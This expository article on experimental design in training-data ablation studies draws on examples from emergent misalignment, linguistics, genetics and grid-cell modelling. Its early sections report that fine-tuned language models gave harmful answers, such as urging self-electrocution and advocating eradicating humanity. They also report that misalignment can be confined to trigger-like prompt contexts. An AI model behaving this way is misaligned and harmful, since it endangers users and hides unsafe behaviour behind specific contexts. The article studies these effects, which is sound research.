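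After this training, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Domingues and colleagues, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the misalignment rate was 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers had selected after seeing results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

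Fine-tuning on insecure code is a compound intervention. It gives the model more programming examples, changes the style of its answers, and may weaken its earlier safety training, as fine-tuning on harmless data can. Betley and colleagues therefore used two control datasets, and neither produced broad misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later used the same controls to fine-tune GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, with seven seeds for each:

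| Training set | User's request | Assistant's answer | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with code | Insecure code, no warning | 20% on eight selected questions, 6% on 48 registered ones (GPT-4o) |
| Secure | Help with code | Secure code | Near zero (GPT-4.1) |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Near zero on the eight standard questions (GPT-4.1) |

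The secure-code control is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on any code would have caused the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that even secure code makes models somewhat less aligned, so they measured emergent misalignment as the difference between models trained on insecure and secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it on both seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four model families tested.

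The runs being compared also need the same number of updates. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 but was no less aligned than its secure-code counterpart, and misalignment appeared only later. A control that stopped at step 8 could therefore look safe even if its data would cause misalignment with more training.

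The educational control rules out the explanation that insecure code in the answers is enough to produce the effect whatever the user asked for. It has the same answers as the insecure dataset and differs only in the requests. A model trained on it doesn't become misaligned, and Betley and colleagues suggested that this is because the assistant's behaviour makes sense without malicious intent. The result fits that hypothesis, but the requests also contain extra text about classes and legitimate purposes, which could have affected the model in some other way.

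Dubiński and colleagues found that this extra text matters. When they worded the test questions like the educational requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while the rate for models trained on secure code was near zero. In GPT-4.1, requesting insecure code for teaching purposes seems to confine the misalignment to similar contexts rather than prevent it. GPT-4o barely showed this pattern, with a rate of 0.3 per cent on the reworded questions.

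### Answer length and matched prompts

Other studies have asked how easily further training can reverse emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then on safe answers GPT-4o had written to the same questions, then on risky advice again. In the initial results, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when the researchers tried to misalign it again.

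Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. Their detailed results mainly support the narrower conclusion that the realignment was no longer permanent.

Length could matter because longer answers give the network more tokens to train on. If safe answers are three times as long as risky ones, 40 safe answers contain as many tokens as 120 risky ones. But shortening an answer can remove warnings or explanations, so matching the lengths could also change the content. Rao and colleagues say that they preserved the meaning. Testing longer risky answers as well, and using several seeds, would give stronger evidence that length was responsible.

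Domingues and colleagues built matched controls into EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause it. For twelve of the datasets they also trained each model on a control with the same prompts but good answers. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and measured each change as a fraction of the room for it to get worse:

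Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives users in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 28 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.2. Across all models and datasets, the average shift was 0.233 after training on the harmful sets and −0.023 after training on the controls. This is good evidence that the answers caused the harm, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself, although each combination had only one run.

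The insecure-code dataset is the one without a prompt-matched control. Domingues and colleagues report that it shares less than 5 per cent of its prompts with the secure-code set, but Dubiński and colleagues describe the prompts in the two sets as the same. If Domingues and colleagues are right, the sets differ in their prompts as well as their answers, and the prompts could partly explain the difference in misalignment between models trained on them.

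Datasets with matched prompts can still have answers of different lengths, which can change the number of updates. Domingues and colleagues sized their batches by tokens, so a dataset with longer examples had fewer in each batch and needed more updates to cover the same number of examples. The problem Rao and colleagues found could therefore also occur in a prompt-matched pair.

A matched control also changes what the experiment measures. For deception, the average shift was 0.429 after harmful training and −0.114 after control training, so training on good answers made the models less deceptive. The effect of training on bad answers is therefore 0.543 when compared with training on good answers, and 0.429 when compared with no fine-tuning.

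The control can also contain part of the cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Suppose the misalignment rates were 4 per cent with upvoted answers, 10 per cent with downvoted answers and zero without fine-tuning. Comparing the two fine-tuned models would give an effect of 6 percentage points, but fine-tuning on the downvoted answers would have raised the rate by 10. Testing the original model as a third arm would show the full increase.

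### Removing the same amount at random

Removing a particular class of training data changes both the content and the amount of data. To find out which change matters, researchers can remove an equal amount of data at random for comparison. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of control to study why language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt.

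Ordinary text contains few lists of worked examples, but it often contains pairs of phrases with a similar pattern, which Chen and colleagues call parallel structures. In one of their examples, a passage contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". Learning to predict the end of the second phrase from the first might teach a model to use examples in a prompt.

To find such pairs, Chen and colleagues tested whether training on an earlier phrase helps a model to predict a later one. Let w be the model's weights, and w′ the weights after one training step on the earlier phrase. If the later phrase consists of a context c and a final token x, the strength of the pair is

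α = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w).

A large positive α means that learning the earlier phrase made the end of the later one easier to predict. For the strongest pairs, the researchers replaced the final token of the later phrase with a random token. They then continued training GPT-2 models, an older family from OpenAI, on the altered text. Accuracy at learning from prompts fell by 51 per cent relative to models trained further on clean text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by only 2 per cent. From a starting accuracy of 60 per cent, these would be falls to about 29 and 59 per cent.

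The random control shows that a general loss of text quality can't explain most of the fall. It doesn't show that parallelism itself was responsible, because the targeted tokens may differ from random ones in other ways. For example, parallel structures often involve repeated phrases or long-distance connections, but the fall persisted when Chen and colleagues excluded each of these patterns. A stricter control could target tokens that are equally easy to predict from the words just before them but aren't part of a parallel structure.

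The way parallel structures were removed also limits what the experiment shows. GPT-2 could already use examples in prompts before the experiment began, and the added noise trained it to predict random tokens where earlier text should have helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is more aggressive than leaving those tokens out of the training updates, and chose it so that the model would unlearn the ability. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that corrupting parallel structures can destroy the ability, but weaker evidence that a model trained from scratch without them would never develop it.

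### Smaller edits and several versions

Researchers can also reduce side effects by editing documents instead of deleting them. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, tried both approaches to study how people learn that some English verbs don't work well in the passive. For example, "The meeting lasted one hour" is fine, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. One hypothesis is that verbs work in the passive when the action affects something, as dropping a cup affects the cup.

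To test this, they put verbs such as "last" into active sentences that had originally contained verbs such as "drop". For example, an edit might turn "A boy dropped the cup" into "A boy lasted the cup". This changes one word and leaves the length and topic of the document almost the same. But it also gives "last" a human subject, when its subjects had mostly been things like meetings and journeys. A small change to the text can therefore change several things the model learns about a word at once.

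Since every version has side effects, a team can also run several versions whose side effects differ. In the invented puzzle experiment, moving from v1 to v2 restores the number of updates and recovers 3 points. Version v3 then replaces repeated text with new text and recovers 2 more, and v4 differs from v3 only in the kind of replacement text and adds another 4. These steps suggest that the number of updates accounts for some of the 8-point loss in v1, which the team couldn't have learned from v1 alone.

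If all the versions had lowered the score by about the same amount, the team could be more confident that the loss of code was responsible. But it would still have to look for side effects that the versions share. For example, all four remove most of the curly brackets, so a puzzle that uses curly brackets could become harder in every version.

### Checking the filter

A control can't correct for a filter that removes the wrong documents. In another experiment, Leong and Linzen tested whether a model learns to reject the passive of a verb because the verb is common in active sentences and rare in passive ones. They took four verbs that work well in the passive, including "drop", and deleted most of their passive sentences, so that the ratio of active to passive sentences matched that of a verb like "last", about 181 to 1. They made twelve altered training sets and trained five models with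 different seeds on each.

They used a grammar-analysis program to find the passive sentences, then checked it for false positives and missed passives. Of 500 sentences that it had labelled passive, 10 were not. Of 500 likely passives found by a simple text search, it had missed 24. Researchers need both figures because deleting the wrong sentences makes an unintended change, and missing passives leaves some of the factor in place.

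As the hypothesis predicted, the models gave the passives of the altered verbs lower probabilities relative to their actives. The verbs that Leong and Linzen left unaltered showed no significant change. This is a useful check on side effects, because a drop caused by the smaller training set or by fewer passives overall should have affected those verbs too. Leong and Linzen removed only a few thousand sentences out of many millions. For larger removals, they suggest adding unrelated sentences to keep the total the same.

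In most cases the altered verbs did not become as unacceptable in the passive as the verbs they were meant to match. Leong and Linzen infer that the models must also use other evidence, but passives that the filtering program missed could explain part of the gap. The program found 1,146 passives of "drop", and the researchers kept 18 in the training data. If the program missed "drop" passives at the same rate as in the check, about 57 more remained. The true ratio of active to passive would then be about 43 to 1 instead of 181 to 1. In a further experiment, the researchers added an invented verb that occurred only in active sentences, so there were no passives for a filter to miss.

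## When several parts of the training could each produce the property

Even when a filter removes everything it targets, a property may survive because something else in the training was enough to produce it. The removed factor may still have helped produce the property in the original network.

### Three documents that teach one fact

Suppose a language model's training data include three documents that give the year a certain bridge opened, and any one of them is enough to teach the model that year. If a team removes any one document and retrains the model, the model still learns the year from the other two. It fails to learn the year only if the team removes all three. A team that removed only one document at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that none of them had taught the model the year.

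The team has applied what lawyers call the *but-for test*, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test for whether an act was in fact a cause. Courts depart from it when two culpable people each do something that was enough on its own to cause the harm, and hold both liable even though neither would be under the test.

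A language model's knowledge is usually a matter of degree. Suppose that after training on k of the three documents, the model gives the correct year with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(4k − 2)).

| Bridge documents in the training data | Probability of the correct year | Fall compared with all three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.995% | none |
| 2 | 99.75% | 0.24 points |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9 points |
| 0 | 11.9% | 88.1 points |

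Removing any one of the three documents lowers the probability by about a quarter of a percentage point, which the team would probably mistake for noise. The three single effects add up to only 0.7 points, but removing all three documents together lowers it by 88 points.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses redundant causes among the components of a finished network. Suppose two neurons both increase the activity of a third, and either alone can bring it close to its maximum. Switching off one has little effect, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time may dismiss both. Mueller argues that such tests systematically miss causes that are each sufficient. The omissions could bias the findings, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

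One objection is that effects in neural networks vary in degree, so even a redundant cause should have some measurable effect. Mueller replies that the effect can be very small, and that researchers often keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found true simultaneous redundancy of this kind in large language models, where several causes of one effect often add up and can therefore be found individually. Such redundancy may be more likely in training data, since many documents repeat the same facts.

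### Testing sets of factors

The legal theorist Richard Wright proposed a test that gives a better answer about the bridge documents. Beckers (2020) explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that Wright counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions that actually existed.

Document 1 and the background conditions are together sufficient for the model to learn the year, even without documents 2 and 3, but the background conditions alone are not. Document 1 is therefore a cause, and so are the other two by the same reasoning. A soup recipe elsewhere in the training data is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it. Beckers writes such cases as equations. If E stands for the learned fact and A and B for two documents, "E = A or B" contains two causal laws, "if A then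 E" and "if B then E", and each document satisfies one of them.

Wright's test is close to Mackie's INUS condition, but for particular events Mackie also requires that no other sufficient condition was present. That requirement would rule out all three documents as causes.

To apply the test to document 1, the team would first remove documents 2 and 3, then check whether also removing document 1 makes a difference. Mueller suggests adding factors as well as removing them. That would also work here, because adding any one of the documents to data that contain none of them teaches the model the year.

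Suppose the model needs any two of the three documents to acquire the property. Removing one document from the full set then changes nothing, and neither does adding one to data with none of them, so neither experiment shows that the documents matter. Each document still passes Wright's test, because any two are sufficient together and none is sufficient alone. Courts hold people liable in cases with this structure too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

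Testing every subset of twenty documents would take at least 1,048,576 training runs, and more if the team trained on each subset with several seeds. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The team would remove the document that matters most, then repeat this with the documents that remain. This may fail when the model needs any two of three documents, because removing any one of them has no effect. The team would do better to start by removing a group it already suspects, such as every document that mentions the bridge, and then put documents back until the model knows the year again.

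### Overdetermination, preemption and compensation

An unchanged result after a removal can have at least three explanations, apart from the removed factor being irrelevant:

| | In the original run | In the run without factor A |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | A and B are both at work, and each is enough | B is still enough |
| Preemption | A produces the property and so keeps B from producing it | B produces it |
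| Compensation | The network learns little from some of the other material | The network learns more from that material, which makes up for the loss of A |

The order of the documents can determine whether the bridge example involves overdetermination or preemption. Language models usually train by predicting the next token, and the learning rule pushes up the score of the correct token by an amount that depends on 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose all three documents are in the same batch and the model starts with p = 0.01. Each document then contributes a push of 0.99 to a single update, which is overdetermination. If document 1 instead comes much earlier and raises p to 0.95, documents 2 and 3 later contribute a push of only 0.05 each, so document 1 has *preempted* them.

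Removing document 1 gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, the team would have to check how well the model in the original run predicted the year just before it trained on each document. The answer may also depend on the seed. If the seed shuffles the documents, each of the three will come first in about a third of the runs, so one model could learn the fact from document 1 while another has already learned it from one of the other two.

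Preemption is difficult for theories of causation. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of causes as things that make a difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that he revised it fairly radically because of doubts about how it handled preemption. Wright's test also gives the wrong answer if the team looks only at which sets of documents are enough. Document 2 is enough by itself, so it passes even if the model already knew the year when it read the document. Wright answers this kind of objection by requiring *causal sufficiency*, which means that the set must lead to the result through causal laws whose conditions were all met. One such law might be "document 2 teaches the year if the model doesn't already know it". In the preemption case the model already knew the year, so document 2 is not a cause. Applying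 the test this way requires knowing how training went, not just its outcome.

Compensation resembles preemption, but what replaces the removed factor need not be a ready-made substitute. In the cow classifier example, the property could be the network's failure to recognise cows on beaches. Some of the cow photographs also contain fences, barns or mud. The original network made little use of these, because grass was a better clue. When the team removes the grass, the retrained network may combine all three, and it will still fail on beaches, which have none of them. Perhaps none of these clues would have been enough alone. The boundary between compensation and preemption isn't sharp, because in both cases the removed factor had left the network with less error to learn from.

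### Genes that make up for missing genes

Geneticists have documented many cases of compensation. They can destroy a gene's function, which is called a *knockout*, or reduce the amount of working RNA or protein that the gene supplies, which is called a *knockdown*. A knockout sometimes has a milder effect than a knockdown, even though it is the more drastic change. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) describes experiments on egfl7, a gene involved in blood vessel development in zebrafish. Knockdown caused severe vessel defects, but most fish with a mutated egfl7 gene had no obvious defects.

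One possible explanation was that the chemical used for the knockdown was toxic. To test this, the experimenters injected the chemical into fish that already had the mutation, and it caused few or no defects. The mutants also made more of some related proteins, called Emilins, while the knockdown fish did not, so the mutants had apparently compensated for the missing gene.

The three cyclin D genes in mice closely parallel the three bridge documents. Knocking down any one of the genes slowed cell division in several cell lines, but mice born without one of them had minimal defects. When experimenters knocked out two, the third became more active, and the mice had minor defects only in tissues where it did not. A researcher who looked only at the mice with one missing gene might have thought each gene was unimportant.

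El-Brolosy and Stainier distinguish compensation from *redundancy*, in which another gene with an overlapping function can cover the loss. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* gives an example of redundancy without compensation. Zebrafish with a defective smyd1b gene have a muscle disease, and extra activity of a related gene, smyd1a, cures it. But the fish don't increase smyd1a activity on their own. Similarly, a training set may contain material that could replace a removed factor but that the network doesn't use.

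Retraining resembles a knockout, because the network develops without the factor from the start. Disabling the grass-detecting units of a finished classifier is more like a knockdown, because the network cannot learn anything else afterwards. If disabling those units removes the failure at the seaside but retraining without grass does not, compensation is a plausible explanation.

Compensation starts differently in a cell than in a neural network. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of compensation that starts when a cell breaks down faulty RNA copied from the mutated gene, not when the cell loses the protein. Deleting the whole gene leaves no faulty RNA to break down, so this compensation doesn't occur and the defects are more severe. It may not be universal, since *Signatures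 of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (Marszałek, Babik and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of it in wild yeast. Deleting documents from a neural network's training data leaves nothing like the faulty RNA to trigger compensation. The network learns from other material because it still makes errors that this material can reduce.

### When any few hundred examples will do

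Research on emergent misalignment includes a large-scale version of the bridge example. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. In one example, a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer is told to avoid courses and watch home renovation shows for six months. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model 44 questions, most unrelated to careers, and collected ten answers to each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9 for how well they fitted human values, and any answer below 3 counted as misaligned.

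To find out whether some examples contributed more than others, Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence on the misaligned answers, removed various portions of the data and trained again. They made 12 runs for each condition, combining four random initialisations with three orders of the data.

| Training data | Number of examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the bad advice | 5,900 | About 45% |
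| A random 20% removed | 4,720 | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% removed | 4,720 | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% removed | 4,720 | Almost 55% |
| Only a random 5% | 295 | About 45%, or slightly more |
| Only a random 1% | 59 | Little misalignment |

Removing 1,180 examples at random barely changed the rate, and removing the 1,180 that seemed to matter most lowered it by only 5 points. The smaller datasets also gave the model fewer updates, so Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of updates. This made almost no difference to the results.

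A random 295 examples were enough for roughly the full rate of misalignment, but no particular 295 were necessary, because the 5,900 examples contain many different sufficient sets. After the removal of any 20 per cent, the remaining 4,720 could still fill sixteen separate groups of 295. If any 295 examples were enough, the team would have to remove more than 95 per cent of the data before the misalignment fell much. The bridge case is similar, except that the model there needs any two of three documents rather than any 295 of 5,900 examples.

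Although this piece of bad advice was not necessary for a high rate of misaligned answers in this setup, the bad advice as a whole was. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95 per cent of the model's answers as aligned.

If any 295 examples are enough, Wright's test counts every example as a cause, because each belongs to some set of exactly 295 that would be too small without it. This is correct, but it doesn't distinguish strong contributors from weak ones. Paulo and colleagues found that specially selected samples of 5 per cent (295 examples) gave misalignment rates as different as 20 and 60 per cent, so it isn't strictly true that any 295 are enough. When they repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1 per cent (59 examples) produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1 per cent produced hardly any.

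Redundancy doesn't explain everything in the table. Removing the least influential fifth of the examples raised the rate by almost 10 points, which couldn't happen if they were merely redundant. Those examples may have diluted the others or counteracted them. The ones with the lowest scores include fairly harmless suggestions, such as a beginners' Excel course for an experienced business analyst. Training only on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad career advice, the narrow task being taught, from about 95 per cent to just under 80. Part of the difference between examples may therefore come from how well they teach that task.

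The final rates don't show whether the surplus examples were preempted causes or overdetermining ones. With 16 examples per update, the full dataset gives about 369 updates and a random 5 per cent gives about 18. The early updates in the full run might have produced most of the misalignment, leaving later examples little to add (preemption), or every part of the run might have contributed (overdetermination). Measuring misalignment at intervals during the full run would help to tell which happened.

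### A beautiful five days

After a factor is removed, the property may also come from something quite different. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" doesn't usually go with a plural. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked whether a language model could learn this construction without seeing it.

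They trained small models from scratch on 100 million words, about as many as a person might plausibly encounter, and averaged the results over three seeds. They then compared the probability a model gave to a correct phrase with those it gave to four faulty versions, after adjusting for how common the words were. One faulty version swapped the adjective and the number, as in "a five beautiful days", and the others left out the article, the adjective or the number. A model got an item right only if the correct phrase had a higher adjusted probability than all four, which gives a chance score of 6.25 per cent.

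Models trained on the full text scored about 70 per cent. Misra and Mahowald then removed all 2,448 instances of the construction that their search had found, and models trained on the remaining text scored 47 per cent. The instances therefore made a difference, but models trained without them still had nearly two thirds of the advantage over chance (40.75 of 63.75 points).

The search may have missed some instances, though it found 17 out of 18 in a check by hand. To test how much a model could learn from a few hundred stray examples, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the instances with a scrambled word order, such as "five beautiful a days". The results hardly changed. When they replaced all the instances this way, models scored 37 per cent on the scrambled order, which they had seen in training, but 43 per cent on the real construction, which they hadn't. Something else in ordinary English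 must have favoured the real construction.

To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed related constructions as well:

- Phrases such as "the beautiful five days", with "the" or a similar word in place of "a" (15,781 cases).
- Phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go" (62,744 cases).
- Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" (571,874 cases). In the original text, adjectives were about 14.6 times as common in that position.

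When the models had seen no instances of the construction itself, removing the phrases with "the" made almost no difference. Removing the plural amounts lowered the probability that the models gave unseen instances by 36.5 per cent on average, and balancing adjectives and numbers also had a large effect. Misra and Mahowald added other text from the same collection to keep the total number of tokens constant. As a control, they also trained models after removing randomly chosen sentences without these constructions, matching the amount of text in the largest removal. These models gave the unseen instances higher scores than the models trained without the plural amounts or without the imbalance between adjectives and numbers.

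Removing the related constructions had smaller effects when the models had seen the construction itself. A team that removed only "a few days" and similar phrases would therefore have underestimated how much models can learn from them. But some of these removals still lowered the scores significantly, so the related phrases contributed even when direct examples were available.

It is less clear whether the models also compensated by learning more from the related phrases once the direct examples were gone. The larger effects fit that explanation, but they could also arise without any such change. In the bridge table, for example, removing the first document causes a drop of only 0.24 points and then removing the second causes a drop of 11.7, although each document always contributes the same amount inside the formula.

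### Ten thousand missing images

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues investigated whether image classifiers learn a concept from a few special pictures or from many ordinary ones. They trained networks on a tenth of ImageNet and looked for two concepts, snakes and a visual pattern in which fine detail gives way to a smooth area, as where fur meets a plain background. They detected each concept with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise it from the activity in one layer of the network.

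Konz and colleagues estimated how important each training image was for the probe's answers. They removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks, and trained new probes on the retrained networks. The probes' accuracy didn't change for either concept. Konz and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks learn a concept from a broad range of images rather than a few.

This fits the pattern in Paulo and colleagues' results, but the evidence is weaker. Most of the importance scores were similar, as Konz and colleagues point out, so the top 10,000 may not have been much more important than the rest. The test for the visual pattern used only 20 images, so one more mistake would have lowered the accuracy by 5 percentage points, and a smaller change could have gone unnoticed. The probes were also trained on their own set of pictures, which stayed the same throughout. This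 set included 2,187 snake photographs, so a probe might have learned to recognise snakes from general features such as texture, even if the network no longer had a concept of a snake.

Above all, none of the removals changed the result. In the bridge example, removing all three documents shows that the model learned the year from them and that the test can detect the loss. The equivalent here would be removing every snake photograph from the networks' training data. Konz and colleagues chose images by their scores, not their content, so some snake photographs may have remained even after the largest removal. If the probe still worked as well on networks trained without any snake photographs, the networks would not have needed them to learn whatever the probe detects.

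## How the effect of a factor depends on the rest of the training setup

When two parts of the training can replace each other, removing either one makes it look unimportant. When each works mainly in combination with the other, removing either one makes it look responsible for nearly everything. In this invented example, a team trains many networks with and without two factors, A and B, and records how often the property appears:

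| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5% | 10% |
| With A | 10% | 85% |

Together, factors A and B raise the rate from 5 to 85 per cent, a gain of 80 points. Removing A from the full setup lowers the rate by 75 points, so A seems to account for 94 per cent of the gain. Removing B has the same effect, so the two shares add up to 188 per cent. Adding A alone to a setup with neither factor raises the rate by only 5 points, or 6 per cent of the gain. Adding B alone does the same, which leaves 70 of the 80 points unexplained.

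This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size here is (85 − 10) − (10 − 5) = 70 points. Those 70 points appear only when A and B are both present, so there is no reason to credit them to either one alone. The team could split them equally, which would give each factor 40 points and a correct total. But changing a single factor never moves the rate by 40 points in this table, so the equal split doesn't predict the result of any of these experiments.

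Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. The bridge documents each contributed the same amount inside the formula, but their effects on the probability differed greatly. Changing the scale doesn't remove the interaction between A and B. Adding either one alone multiplies the odds of the property by about 2.1. If the two effects multiplied together, the rate with both factors would be 19 per cent, but it was 85 per cent.

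### Analysing variance and analysing causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin discussed this problem in his 1974 paper *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two people both lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each person's bricks. But if one person lays all the bricks and the other makes the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar doesn't tell us who contributed more. For the same reason, Lewontin thought it absurd to say that so many inches of a person's height come from genes and so many from the environment.

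Scientists often ask a different question instead: how much of the variation in a population goes with differences in each factor? The standard method, *analysis of variance*, divides an individual's deviation from the average into parts:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Here Y is the individual's height and μ is the population average. G is the average height of everyone with the same genes, E is the average for everyone in the same environment, GE is the interaction, and e is random variation. G and E are averages over the people in the population, so the result can change when the mix of people changes, even if genes and environments affect height as before.

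The same thing happens with training runs. Suppose two laboratories obtain the rates in the table above, and both include A in half of their setups. The first laboratory includes B in 90 per cent of its setups and the second in 10 per cent, independently of A. Leaving aside random differences between seeds, the variation in the rate divides as follows:

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for the interaction |
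|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory (B in 90% of setups) | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Second laboratory (B in 10% of setups) | 12% | 50% | 38% |

A looks dominant in the first laboratory and minor in the second, though it works the same way in both. Lewontin argued that researchers should study the *norm of reaction*, the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The two-by-two table of rates is a small norm of reaction, and it is the same for both laboratories.

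Lewontin also warned that removing a source of variation doesn't always reduce the total. If the second laboratory removed the variation in B by putting it in every setup, the variance in the rate would become nearly five times as large, because A would then make a difference of 75 points in all of them.

Norms of reaction are hard to measure in people, because researchers can't raise the same person in several environments. Lewontin describes a fruit fly experiment that measured how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the survival curves crossed, so a chromosome that did well at one temperature could do badly at another. Retraining networks is more like the fly experiment, because researchers can repeat a design in as many setups as their resources allow.

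### When it makes sense to divide up an effect

The philosopher Robert Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, proposes measuring the strength of a cause as a difference between two outcomes:

efficacy of C = E(C and W₁) − E(C₀ and W₀)

C is the cause, C₀ is the alternative, and E is the resulting level of the effect. W₁ and W₀ are the background conditions, which should match as closely as possible. A retraining experiment makes the same kind of comparison, so any figure for a factor's effect needs to be reported with the background conditions and the alternative used.

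Northcott illustrates this with invented heights for corn plants, in centimetres:

| | SuperGro fertiliser | FastGro fertiliser | Green fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive strain | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal strain | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap strain | 135 | 105 | 75 |

For the tallest plant, SuperGro added 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilisers, and the expensive strain added 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains. But the plant would not have grown at all if it had lacked either its genes or a habitable environment, so each accounts for all 145 cm when compared with its absence. Northcott sees no paradox, because having both rather than neither also makes a difference of 145 cm. The shares of 94 per cent for A and B also pose no paradox if we read them as answers to two separate questions, one about what would happen without A and the other about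 what would happen without B.

An effect can validly be divided between two factors when they are *additive*, meaning that each makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. If the four rates had been 5, 25, 45 and 65 per cent, A would add 20 points with or without B, and B would add 40 with or without A. The team could then credit a third of the 60-point gain to A and two thirds to B. The corn heights are additive too, but the size of SuperGro's effect still depends on the alternative. It adds 30 cm compared with FastGro and 60 cm compared with Green.

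The team should also state the range over which it found the effects to be additive. A small interaction in its own data doesn't justify a wider claim. In the first laboratory, A's effect falls from 75 points to 5 when B is absent, but the interaction accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation because few of the setups lack B.

Large surveys of training settings can hide interactions in the same way. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports a sweep over 1,000 combinations of three settings in a model of navigation, with one seed per combination. It summarises the effect of a setting by averaging over the 100 combinations of the other two. Such an average can show whether the setting matters overall, but it can hide an effect that vanishes or reverses at some values of the other two. With only one run per combination, it is also hard to distinguish an interaction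 among all three settings from random variation between seeds.

### Do networks that track position develop grid cells?

*Grid cells* are neurons in mammals' brains that each fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a triangular lattice, which researchers often call hexagonal. Many neuroscientists think these cells help with *path integration*, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. Researchers have trained networks to do this and looked for units with similar firing patterns. In 2018, Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues also link path integration to hexagonal grids, under constraints they describe as simple and biologically plausible.

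In a typical experiment, a simulated animal wanders around a square arena. The network receives the animal's velocity at each moment and has to report its position. Researchers must choose the form of the target output, which could be a pair of coordinates or could imitate *place cells*, brain cells that fire when an animal is at a particular location. An artificial place cell might have a simple bump of activity around its location, or a bump with an inhibitory surround, a ring in which its activity falls below the resting level.

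In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks while varying the target output, the architecture, the learning rule and other settings. They counted a network as tracking position if its error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-like firing. Most networks tracked position, but few had grid cells.

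Whether the networks developed grids depended heavily on the target output. Networks trained to output coordinates or simple bumps did not develop them. Networks trained on bumps with a surround could, but almost only with one version of the surround, and modest changes to the width of the bumps could make the grids disappear. In a search using another version, only one of 1,086 runs beat the grid scores typical of the successful version, and two more runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the artificial place cells varied sizes and several locations each, as in real brains, the networks still tracked position but did not develop grids.

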